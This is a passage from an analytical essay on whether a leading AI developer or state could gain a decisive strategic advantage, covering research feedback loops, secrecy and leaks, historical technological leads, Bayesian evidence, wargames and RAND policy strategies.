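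Some limits would let acceleration start and then stop it. For example, training might depend on two processes that each use half the computing, and AI could improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient would roughly halve the total computing required, but improving it further would save almost nothing. Data could have a similar effect. One researcher cited in the paper thinks most apparent progress in algorithms really comes from better data, although AI may learn to produce some of that data itself.

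Acceleration might also be confined to tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all tasks. In that case, a leader might gain a large advantage in finding software vulnerabilities and a much smaller one in planning a war or running an economy.

### Whether the speed-up stays with the leader

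Even feedback too weak to sustain itself could extend a lead if only the leader had it. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart and AI doubles only the leader's pace. After six months, the gap equals a year of progress at the old rate. If the follower can buy the same AI, both laboratories double their pace and the gap stays at six months of progress at the old rate. The follower can now cover that gap in three months, so selling the AI shortens the leader's lead in time.

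So far, companies have mostly sold their tools. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, so its benefits reach well beyond Anthropic. Rivals that Anthropic refuses to serve have allegedly used it through fraudulent accounts.

The leader can still use each model internally before selling it. If it holds back a model for two months, and the model makes research 20% faster than anything rivals can buy, it gains about 12 days of progress. If the model makes research twice as fast, the gain is two months, and if ten times as fast, 18 months. Holding models back therefore adds little to a lead while speed-ups are modest, but it could add a lot if they became large.

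Even with access to the same model, rivals would not be equal. As of August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A rival would need enough compute to run a similar number, and more for the experiments those agents designed. If compute is the main bottleneck, it slows the leader's feedback loop but also protects the leader from rivals with fewer chips. Better models can also bring the leader more money for chips, including from rivals that buy its tools. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending.

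Improvements shared between companies could matter more than those a single company keeps to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that sharing improvements can make the field's progress self-amplifying even when no organisation could achieve this alone. Suppose two equal laboratories each get 60% of the feedback needed for self-amplifying progress from their own improvements and 50% from the other's. Each then has 110%, and progress accelerates for both. If one stops sharing and the other does the same, each falls back to 60%.

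The benefit has to be mutual. A leader that learns almost nothing from its followers loses little by cutting them off, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thinks its rivals could learn from it. But if the leader's own feedback is still below one, secrecy will not make its progress self-sustaining, and it must keep adding people and chips to maintain its pace. Once its feedback exceeds one, it could stop selling and publishing and keep accelerating alone for as long as its chips and remaining ideas allowed.

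## Which past technological leads are the right comparison

A company that could keep accelerating alone would be in a very different position from the pioneers in the first-mover studies, whose rivals could always enter the market. People who expect AI to bring lasting dominance therefore tend to compare it with technologies that decided wars and empires, such as steamships and the atomic bomb. Sceptics more often cite electricity or computing, which many countries adopted and none monopolised.

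### Kokotajlo's argument from a thirty-year lead

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo made the most explicit argument from military history in a piece published by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop. He accepted his opponents' premise that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

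Kokotajlo began by claiming that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He thought no state ever dominated the world this way because a few leading countries always kept one another in check.

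He then shortened the lead in proportion to the pace of technology. If 30 years was enough at the old pace, three years should be enough when technology moves ten times faster, and 0.3 years (just under four months) when it moves 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.

Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, acknowledged that the starting figure is a guess. It also applies to a great power whose factories, weapons and trained soldiers are all a generation ahead, whereas an AI company three years ahead might have better software and no other advantage. A smaller actor would presumably need a longer lead than Germany. Even the German army of 1939 would have arrived in a world that could not make its aviation fuel or spare parts.

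### The mistake he found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument for a different reason. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in clock time.

Suppose the follower gains access to 100 new ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that it has kept secret. The follower needs three years to reach the leader's present level. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

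The review compares a technological lead to the gap between two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The gap stays at three seconds if each car relies only on its own engine, but if a strong wind behind both cars provided 90% of the acceleration, the lead would grow slightly in distance and shrink dramatically in time. The wind represents public research, which speeds everyone up. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader producing only a small fraction of overall progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead during the takeoff as it would have been to extend a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

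A commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the number of hoarded ideas instead of on time. Kokotajlo thought that this could be a better model. If dominance takes 30 years of ordinary progress, or 3,000 ideas in the example, faster research does not lower that requirement. It only helps the leader meet it sooner, and how much sooner depends on the share of new ideas that the leader discovers and keeps to itself. If the follower learns only what is public and nothing leaks, the leader's hoard would grow from 300 to 3,000 in:

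| Pace of research | 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own secrets | 30% are its own secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 24 years | 6 years |
| 100 times faster | 2.4 years | 8 months |

Kokotajlo's revised view fits this pattern. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that such leads are common, but he no longer thought a project could easily maintain one. A decisive advantage becomes less likely as AI progress is distributed more widely. But he thought a company would probably gain one if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagined such a company taking over its own government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

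### Why the speed of leaks matters

The table assumes that secrets never leak. If they do, the number the leader holds depends on how many ideas it discovers before the older ones leak. Suppose 30% of its new ideas are its own and each stays secret for a year. At the original pace, it would have about 43 secrets at any time. At 100 times that pace, it would have about 4,300, which is more than the example requires. But if secrets also leaked 100 times faster, it would still have only about 43.

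Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up only a little, because spies would still have to work their way into human organisations. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He used the same reasoning to explain why Britain failed to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself, despite laws against exporting it. Spies and entrepreneurs had decades to smuggle blueprints and expertise out of a whole economy. An AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months.

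He was not very confident about this, and there are reasons to expect faster leaks. A thief who copies a trained model gets the result of thousands of ideas at once. Followers would also have AI to help them understand what they had stolen, as Davidson later argued in his exchange with Kokotajlo. After the review, Kokotajlo still expected leaks to lag behind the technology, but he was unsure whether that would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

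Hoarding also costs money. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, with its parent company covering the losses. He thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. That would be harder if AI were making the economy grow very fast, because rivals that sold their technology could reinvest the income and soon outspend the project's backers. A government could avoid this problem by taxing those rivals.

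### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that a country willing to use nuclear weapons automatically wins every conflict with one that has none, and that superintelligence would be a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense. The American advantage was much smaller than this suggests.

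According to declassified figures, the US stockpile held two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored in parts, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all based in New Mexico. Each bomb had the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, so the 13 bombs of 1947 together had about a tenth of the explosive force of the 2.7 million tons of bombs that the Allies dropped in the European war. Germany kept fighting under that bombardment until Allied armies occupied it. The comparison is rough, since one atomic bomb could destroy the centre of a city in an instant.

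In May 1949, a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians dispute how much because the Soviet Union declared war in the same week that the United States dropped its two bombs. The American nuclear monopoly may also have discouraged Stalin from attacking the aircraft that supplied West Berlin during the blockade of 1948–49. But it did not prevent the blockade or the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. It also did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

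Restraint explains part of this. Astral Codex Ten attributes American restraint to leaders who "weren't psychos". However, the committee's estimates suggest that even a ruthless government could not have been sure of winning quickly. By mid-1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, so the American numerical lead was greater after the monopoly ended than during most of it.

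A leader in AI might not face the same production delay, because it could run a new model on all its suitable chips within days, whereas the United States needed years to produce enough plutonium and uranium. Four years would be a very long monopoly if the model's power over rivals came through software, but the late 1940s would be a closer parallel if the model had to design and build weapons first.

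### Britain in China and Spain in the Americas

In its first war with Qing China, from 1839 to 1842, Britain used a technological lead to defeat a much larger country quickly. China had more than 400 million people and an economy several times the size of Britain's. Britain sent about 4,000 soldiers in 1840 and had roughly 10,000 there by 1842. Its steamers could travel up shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against the current. In July 1842, British forces took Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain towards Beijing crossed the Yangtze. China signed a treaty the next month, agreeing to cede Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars.

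In 1860, a British and French force of about 18,000 occupied Beijing while the Qing government was also fighting an enormous civil war. Yet Britain never governed China, and the dynasty lasted until 1912. With superior ships and guns, Britain could force China to accept a treaty, but ruling hundreds of millions of people would have taken far more soldiers and officials than it was willing to send. Other powers also claimed the trading rights that Britain had won.

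Spain did take over whole empires, with even smaller forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Steel weapons, guns and horses alone were not enough. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. A smallpox epidemic then killed many of its people, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

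Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa had just won a civil war that followed an earlier ruler's death, possibly from smallpox. Even with allies among peoples the Incas had conquered, the Spaniards did not defeat the last independent Inca state until 1572.

Disease helped the Spanish independently of their technology, so these conquests overstate what the technology could achieve. The alliances are more relevant to AI. They support Kokotajlo's point that small groups can gain control of much larger ones, since a leader that could find and exploit divisions among its rivals would need less strength of its own. But Tlaxcala had thousands of soldiers to offer, and an AI leader would need partners with comparable resources.

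China and the American empires were far behind their European opponents in technology. The Aztecs had no iron tools or ocean-going ships, and China had no steam-powered navy in 1840. Britain's lead over France was much shorter and did not let it dictate terms to France. The leading AI developers are months apart, so the rivalry between European powers is a closer comparison than the conquest of Mexico. Colonial history may be a better guide to what could happen to countries with no advanced AI of their own.

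### How rare sudden jumps have been

A leader could open a gap as wide as these with a sudden advance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such advances in the history of technology. The researchers chose inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, collected data on a relevant measure, and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate had come at once. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

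Researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors, looking for sudden jumps in progress. In twelve trends, at least one jump clearly stood out from the earlier data and equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps. Because the researchers had looked for jumps, they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One tracked the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other tracked image recognition up to AlexNet's appearance in 2012, although the image data went back only two years.

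One of the ten events was the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that over roughly 1,000 years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts counts this as about 7,000 years of progress, but found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. That helps explain why the United States still had only 13 bombs in 1947.

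A technology can also jump far above the previous trend without giving its owner a lead over rivals. In 1919, the first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, but several teams had been preparing for the same flight. Some jumps brought their owners little benefit. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air during the First World War, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

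Gradual progress can produce a sudden change in what a country can do. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range for years before 1919, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Similarly, the first intercontinental missiles in 1957 cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone who had followed the trends in rocket speed could have predicted that jump. AI might likewise improve steadily and then, within a short time, become good enough to disable a rival's defences.

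Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the growth curve it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was hyperbolic. The study is therefore good evidence against frequent jumps, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require any single jump. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and shipbuilders took about 40 years to exceed its size.

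### Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies the slower changes that come from general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy. He says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies have an impact only when they spread to potential users, and that electricity had such users in nearly every industry. So the country that adopts a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it.

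*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the book that includes Ding's reply, covers his cases. Britain benefited from mechanisation because it had many engineers and ways to connect them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but American companies made wider use of computers.

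Japan is an especially useful case because the theory that inventors win predicted it would overtake America, and it never did. Ding says Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, and its output per person about 85%. A reviewer, David Kang, objects that Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was so much smaller.

Ding applies the argument to AI in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) and thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. If he is right, a short lead in models may matter less than the number of engineers who can put them to use, and a follower could overtake the leader by using AI more widely.

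Ding's argument does not directly address a decisive strategic advantage. He told ECIPE (2025) that he tries to explain how technology gave Britain economic leadership, not its whole rise as a great power. The winners in his cases became more productive than their rivals without gaining control over them. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will have such wide uses. Ding replies that researchers have tried to identify them early, for instance by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents.

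The theory also depends on slow adoption. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about another 20 years to reach half. Workers had to learn new skills, and owners had to redesign their buildings. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it can replace workers and so drive its own adoption.

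If AI made adoption 10 to 100 times faster, a delay of 40 years would shrink to between four years and five months. Kokotajlo calculates that a decisive lead would shrink from 30 years by the same factor. If both shrink equally, the leader gets no extra time to exploit its lead before others put the technology to use. It gains only if invention speeds up more than adoption and copying do. A leader whose own factories and army were slow to change would lose part of that gain.

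### How the choice of cases affects the evidence

Kokotajlo's examples of colonial conquest are well known because the conquerors won, and a list that omits failures makes a technological lead look more reliable than it was. In January 1842, seven months before Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanking on China, Afghan forces destroyed almost all of a British column of about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 civilians retreating from Kabul. In 1528, seven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, a Spanish expedition of about 300 men marched into Florida, and only four reached Mexico.

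Ding's cases have the opposite bias. He says every country he studies was among the six most powerful in the world at the time, so his cases exclude any country that had already lost its independence to a more advanced invader. He finds that several great powers shared in each technological revolution, but we can learn little from this about how often a lead had eliminated a weaker state from the competition.

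Nobody has ever dominated the whole world, but only a few past technological leads were large enough to make the attempt plausible, so sceptics who count every lead overstate their evidence. If there had been five such leads, each with a 20% chance of producing world domination, there would still be about a one in three chance that none did. The record is enough to reject the idea that large leads usually bring domination, but not to show that the risk from any one of them is negligible.

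A fairer sample would include every state that gained a large lead in an important military technology, whether or not the lead had any effect. It would record how far behind the nearest rival was, how quickly the leader could produce the new weapons, and how it tried to use them. The nuclear monopoly would be one of many cases, alongside conquests, failed invasions, and leads that ended before anyone used them.

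## Why the claim is hard to test before the event

Even a complete record of past technological leads would include no product that did most of its owner's research. Today's AI market is a closer comparison, and followers there are months behind. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that denies AI has any decisive threshold also reports that America's lead over China has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. This short lead is weak evidence against such a threshold, because someone who expects a decisive lead later would also expect short leads now.

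RAND's report on decisive economic advantage contrasts the view that early advantages erode with the view that a leader could entrench its position permanently. The two views differ on what happens once AGI exists. Until then, staff change jobs, methods leak, companies sell their best tools to one another, and the feedback that might widen a leader's advantage is still weak. Both views therefore predict roughly the market that exists today.

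### How little a short lag changes the odds

Under Bayes' rule, how much an observation should change a belief depends on how probable the observation is if the belief is true compared with how probable it is if the belief is false. When the two probabilities are nearly equal, the belief should hardly change.

Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a decisive lead in AI is possible. They think followers would be close behind today with a probability of 80% if such a lead is possible, and 90% if it is not. Once they see that followers are in fact close behind, the chance becomes:

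(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18%

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The result depends mainly on the ratio between 80% and 90%, and other assumptions or observations would give a different ratio:

| Observation | Probability if a decisive lead is possible | Probability if it is not | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers are close behind today | 80% | 90% | 18% |
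| The same, if the claim implies that leads should already be widening | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| Followers are still close behind two years after AI takes over most research | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Followers are far behind today | 20% | 10% | 33% |

The second row covers the view that AI already speeds up its developers' research enough for the leader to pull away. Today's short lags count heavily against that version of the claim. In the third row, the lag is just as short but far more informative because it comes later, when the feedback would have had time to work.

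The example also helps explain why evidence from the AI market has not settled the argument. The observation in the first row would move a believer from 80% to 78% and a sceptic from 5% to about 4.5%. Ten independent observations like it would lower a 20% probability to 7%. But monthly measurements of the same few companies are not independent, because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips, so a series of them is closer to one observation than to ten.

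### Why better evidence is hard to get

AGI will probably arrive only once, so researchers are unlikely to have many cases to compare, as a drug trial does when it compares thousands of treated patients with thousands of others. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes a single arrival in its model of two competing countries, where the game ends as soon as either country develops AGI. Researchers can simulate the event many times, as Sytsma did, but the results depend on the ranges of values they assume.

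Exercises with human players are another substitute. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which participants face an acute crisis that also marks a step toward transformative AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* recounts one scenario that RAND ran in six sessions in 2025. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can find and repair software flaws automatically. As the system patches Chinese networks, the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to them. Cyberattacks then hit American industry, banking and telecommunications, and the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible.

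Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it ended, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. The exercise is useful evidence about how officials might behave if they suspected a decisive lead. But it cannot show whether the lead would have been decisive, because the scenario's designers chose what the Chinese system could do.

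If rivals believe a forecast of dominance and act on it, they may prevent what it predicted, which makes the claim harder to test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate, and they base their theory of deterrence on this response. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that a decisive lead is possible, and that if it is, warned rivals would stop the leader three times out of four and the leader would otherwise take control. Seeing nobody take control would then lower the 20% only to about 16%. Even after AGI arrived, people could disagree about whether the danger had been imaginary or the warnings had worked.

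A forecast can also help bring about the situation it describes. If governments believe that second place is worthless, they may spend heavily on one national project, restrict what its researchers publish and cut off foreign customers. Each of these steps would slow the technology's diffusion.

Secrecy hides the most informative evidence. In the cyber exercise, players lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that states can probably see much of one another's AI projects currently, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that if better software let a project make the same progress with fewer chips, rivals would lose sight of it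 at about the time its progress mattered most.

Existing tests of AI systems also become unreliable as the systems improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the leader's true horizon were 64 hours and the follower's 16, such a test could report both as "at least 16 hours" and miss the fourfold gap.

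Longer tasks would solve this only temporarily. With horizons doubling every four months, tasks four times as long would be long enough for only eight more months. They would also take longer to prepare. Timing one person on each of 50 month-long tasks would require more than four years of skilled work. Evaluators can rank models without using human time by having them compete directly, but a ranking does not show whether the winner can do anything that would give its owner power over rivals.

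### What would separate the two views

The claim can look empty because it is consistent with short leads today, long leads later, and nobody ever dominating. This criticism is fair for some versions. Mateusz's theoretical thesis in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, that some achievable AI technology would be decisive, specifies no date or level of capability. Its defenders can therefore explain any leader's failure to dominate by saying that the right technology has not arrived yet.

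The opposite view, that followers will eventually catch up, can be just as hard to refute. RAND notes that people who expect diffusion are mainly uncertain about its speed and do not doubt long-run convergence. A 30-year gap would be compatible with that belief, although the follower might lose its independence in the meantime.

Both views become testable if their supporters say in advance what they expect, and when. For example, someone could predict that within two years of AI taking over most research at the leading laboratory, its systems will be at least ten times as capable as the follower's on some agreed measure. If AI did take over the research and the gap stayed at twofold, that prediction would be wrong. Four kinds of observation would help, ideally starting before then:

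| What to watch | If a decisive lead is developing | If rivals are keeping up | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between leader and follower | It widens over several generations of models | It stays stable or narrows | Results for released models, but few for internal ones |
| Pace of research | Successive doublings of capability take less and less time, without matching growth in staff and chips | Progress speeds up only when companies add staff and chips | Model releases, plus whatever companies disclose about staff and chips |
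| Diffusion | Followers need longer to reproduce each new ability, or fall further behind while they do so | Followers reproduce it before the leader has moved far ahead | Copies of released abilities, but not most thefts or internal methods |
| Compute | One actor's share keeps rising | Several actors keep comparable shares | Estimates of chip sales and large data centres, but little about how companies use them |

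These signs were mixed in late 2026. Compute was already concentrated in the United States, but the lag in public rankings was still months long, and Epoch AI's index had climbed at a steady rate since September 2024.

In the diffusion row, observers should compare the delay with the current pace of progress, because when progress speeds up, the gap grows even if the delay stays the same.

Each sign can also appear when no decisive lead is possible. A gap may widen because a follower made a bad technical choice, and a company's share of compute may rise because it has more customers to serve. Several signs together would be stronger evidence. If each were three times as likely when a decisive lead is possible as when it is not, seeing one would raise the estimated chance that such a lead is possible from 20% to 43%, and seeing two independent ones would raise it to 69%. But the signs are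 unlikely to be independent. A single large purchase of chips could increase the leader's share of compute, speed up its research and widen its lead, so counting these as three separate pieces of evidence would make an observer too confident.

Better disclosure would let regulators, if not the public, see the private entries in the table. RAND recommends compute registries, licensing, facility audits and incident reporting, because a state must know what its own AI industry is doing before it can prove to a rival that it is complying with an agreement. The same records could show how many chips a laboratory uses for research and whether its progress is faster than its resources would explain.

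The evidence might still come too late. On the hyperbolic path described earlier, the leader's advantage grows from 25% to thirteenfold in under a year, with most of the increase in the last month. An annual audit could easily miss it, and so could a monthly audit that took six weeks to publish. The indicators also provide little evidence about the last two steps in the argument. A widening gap in capability does not prove that the leader could find a rival's submarines, and a state that had found them would keep that secret.

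Forecasts do not make up for the missing evidence, since few people have published a probability for decisive advantage itself. In 2019 Kokotajlo gave the most direct estimate, 30% or more, but he later withdrew the argument behind it. The large surveys of AI researchers cover related questions, such as how fast progress will become, and a high probability of fast progress does not imply an equally high probability of dominance. If each of the four steps in the argument had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be a 24% chance that all four hold.

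Security specialists have not reached a common view either. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and found such deep technical uncertainty about AI's future characteristics that it allowed radically different and often incompatible pictures of the security landscape. Barnett and Scher, who consider AI likely to cause a catastrophe by default, list about 400 research questions, including how to measure America's lead and how an American national project might turn advanced AI into a decisive strategic advantage.

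### How strategists choose without an answer

Governments have to decide how fast to build AI, and what defences to pay for, before anyone can settle the question. One group of RAND researchers models when racing is worthwhile, another proposes preparing for a dangerous transition regardless of who is ahead, and a third advises the United States to keep several strategies available.

The model by Abraham and colleagues has two countries, each of which chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If the country that wins or its rival has accelerated, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such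 as misuse, loss of control or war. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first. Take A as 100, B as 40 and x as 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, and since first place is worth 60 more than second, the gain is 12. If c is 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and end up with 65 each, although mutual caution would have given them 70. If c is 20, neither wants to accelerate if it expects the other to be cautious, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would lose c either way.

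In this model, a decisive lead matters because it makes second place worth much less. Suppose c is 15, and B is 40 if the lead is not decisive but almost zero if it is. The gain from accelerating is then 12 if the lead is not decisive, which leaves room for cooperation, and about 20 if it is, which does not. An unsure country would do better by racing, whatever its rival did, once it put the chance of a decisive lead above 37.5%. On these illustrative payoffs, lowering that estimate from 20% to 18% would not change policy, but a few strong signs from the table of indicators could reverse it.

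Misjudging whether the lead is decisive is harmful in either direction. If both countries race because they wrongly believe it is decisive, each receives 55 when it could have had 70. If one country alone stays cautious because it wrongly believes the lead is not decisive, it can expect 15 instead of the 35 it would have expected from racing too. In this example, the individual country loses more from the second mistake (20) than from the first (15), which helps explain why a government might race on weak evidence. But the first mistake harms both countries, and the comparison would change if the shared danger were larger.

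Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each round and smaller returns along the way. With the same payoffs and c at 5, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable when being cautious earns about 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, being cautious has to earn 7 more per round. Caution is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still seems distant.

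In the model, the two countries agree on the size of the prize and the danger, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The disagreement over decisive advantage makes it doubtful that they would agree on the prize and the danger. If Washington thinks second place is worthless and Beijing expects to catch up, Washington may accelerate, and Beijing will accelerate in response. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that differing perceptions or an advantage for the second mover would change the results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends another set of race games to dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

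In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI. They do not propose a way to win the race, nor do they want to slow it. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. In a RAND podcast, they compared the task to running unmapped rapids, where staying afloat is a large part of success and the government has little control over the current.

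The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it, so it had reason to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both had forces that could survive an attack, so their leaders could wait. Frelinger and Mueller hope that resilience would likewise give governments time to find out what a rival's AI can do before they respond. Resilience also affects whether the disputed claim is true, since a lead that would be decisive against a fragile country may not be decisive against one that can withstand an initial attack.

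Building resilience works only if the transition is slow enough for defences to keep up. Frelinger thinks the transition could last much longer than some people imagine, because AI will develop unevenly across uses. If he is wrong and one country's systems pull far ahead within weeks, countermeasures designed for the previous generation might fail, and the United States, having spent heavily on them, could have less to spend on keeping its lead. If resilience proved unnecessary, the loss would be mostly money, and stronger networks and power supplies would still be useful for other reasons.

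RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026) recommends a strategy called "Freedom of Action". The paper treats the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage as one of five unresolved uncertainties, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter (*Import AI 473*, 2026). The others are how close dangerous AI is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether a state can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad.

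The paper compares seven strategies that depend on different answers to this question. Under "dominance", the United States leads AI development and suppresses other programmes, which makes sense only if it can gain and keep a decisive advantage. If the technology spreads anyway, the United States would have antagonised other countries for a position it could not hold. Under "deterrence", the United States halts its own frontier development and prevents or destroys foreign programmes. If it cannot suppress them, its rivals continue after it has stopped. A moratorium requires restraint that countries can verify. "Acceleration" relies on competition to produce safety as a by-product of useful AI, and if that fails, it may be too late to try anything else. The remaining three are joint development with other countries including China, informal coordination combined with preparation for AI incidents,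 and, as a last resort, protected settlements where some people could survive.

Freedom of Action postpones the choice among these. The United States would pay now for better information about frontier AI, technology to verify agreements, security agencies able to use AI, and plans for emergencies. In a presentation of the strategy, RAND's Matt Chessen argues that committing too early or too late closes off options. Clark concludes that the United States needs to spend a lot of money to keep its options open. He thinks it is mostly accelerating at present, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts or brakes.

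Keeping options open is most valuable if the government can learn which one to use before it has to choose. Suppose the right strategy would produce 50 more units of benefit than a wrong one, and the government's current best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Perfect information would be worth 20 units, because it would correct the guess in the other 40% of cases. If preparing used up 10 units and had no other benefit, it would be worthwhile only if the information had a better than even chance of arriving in time. A slow transition with good monitoring might meet that condition, but a secret or very fast one probably would not, and the government would then have to commit with little more evidence than it has now.
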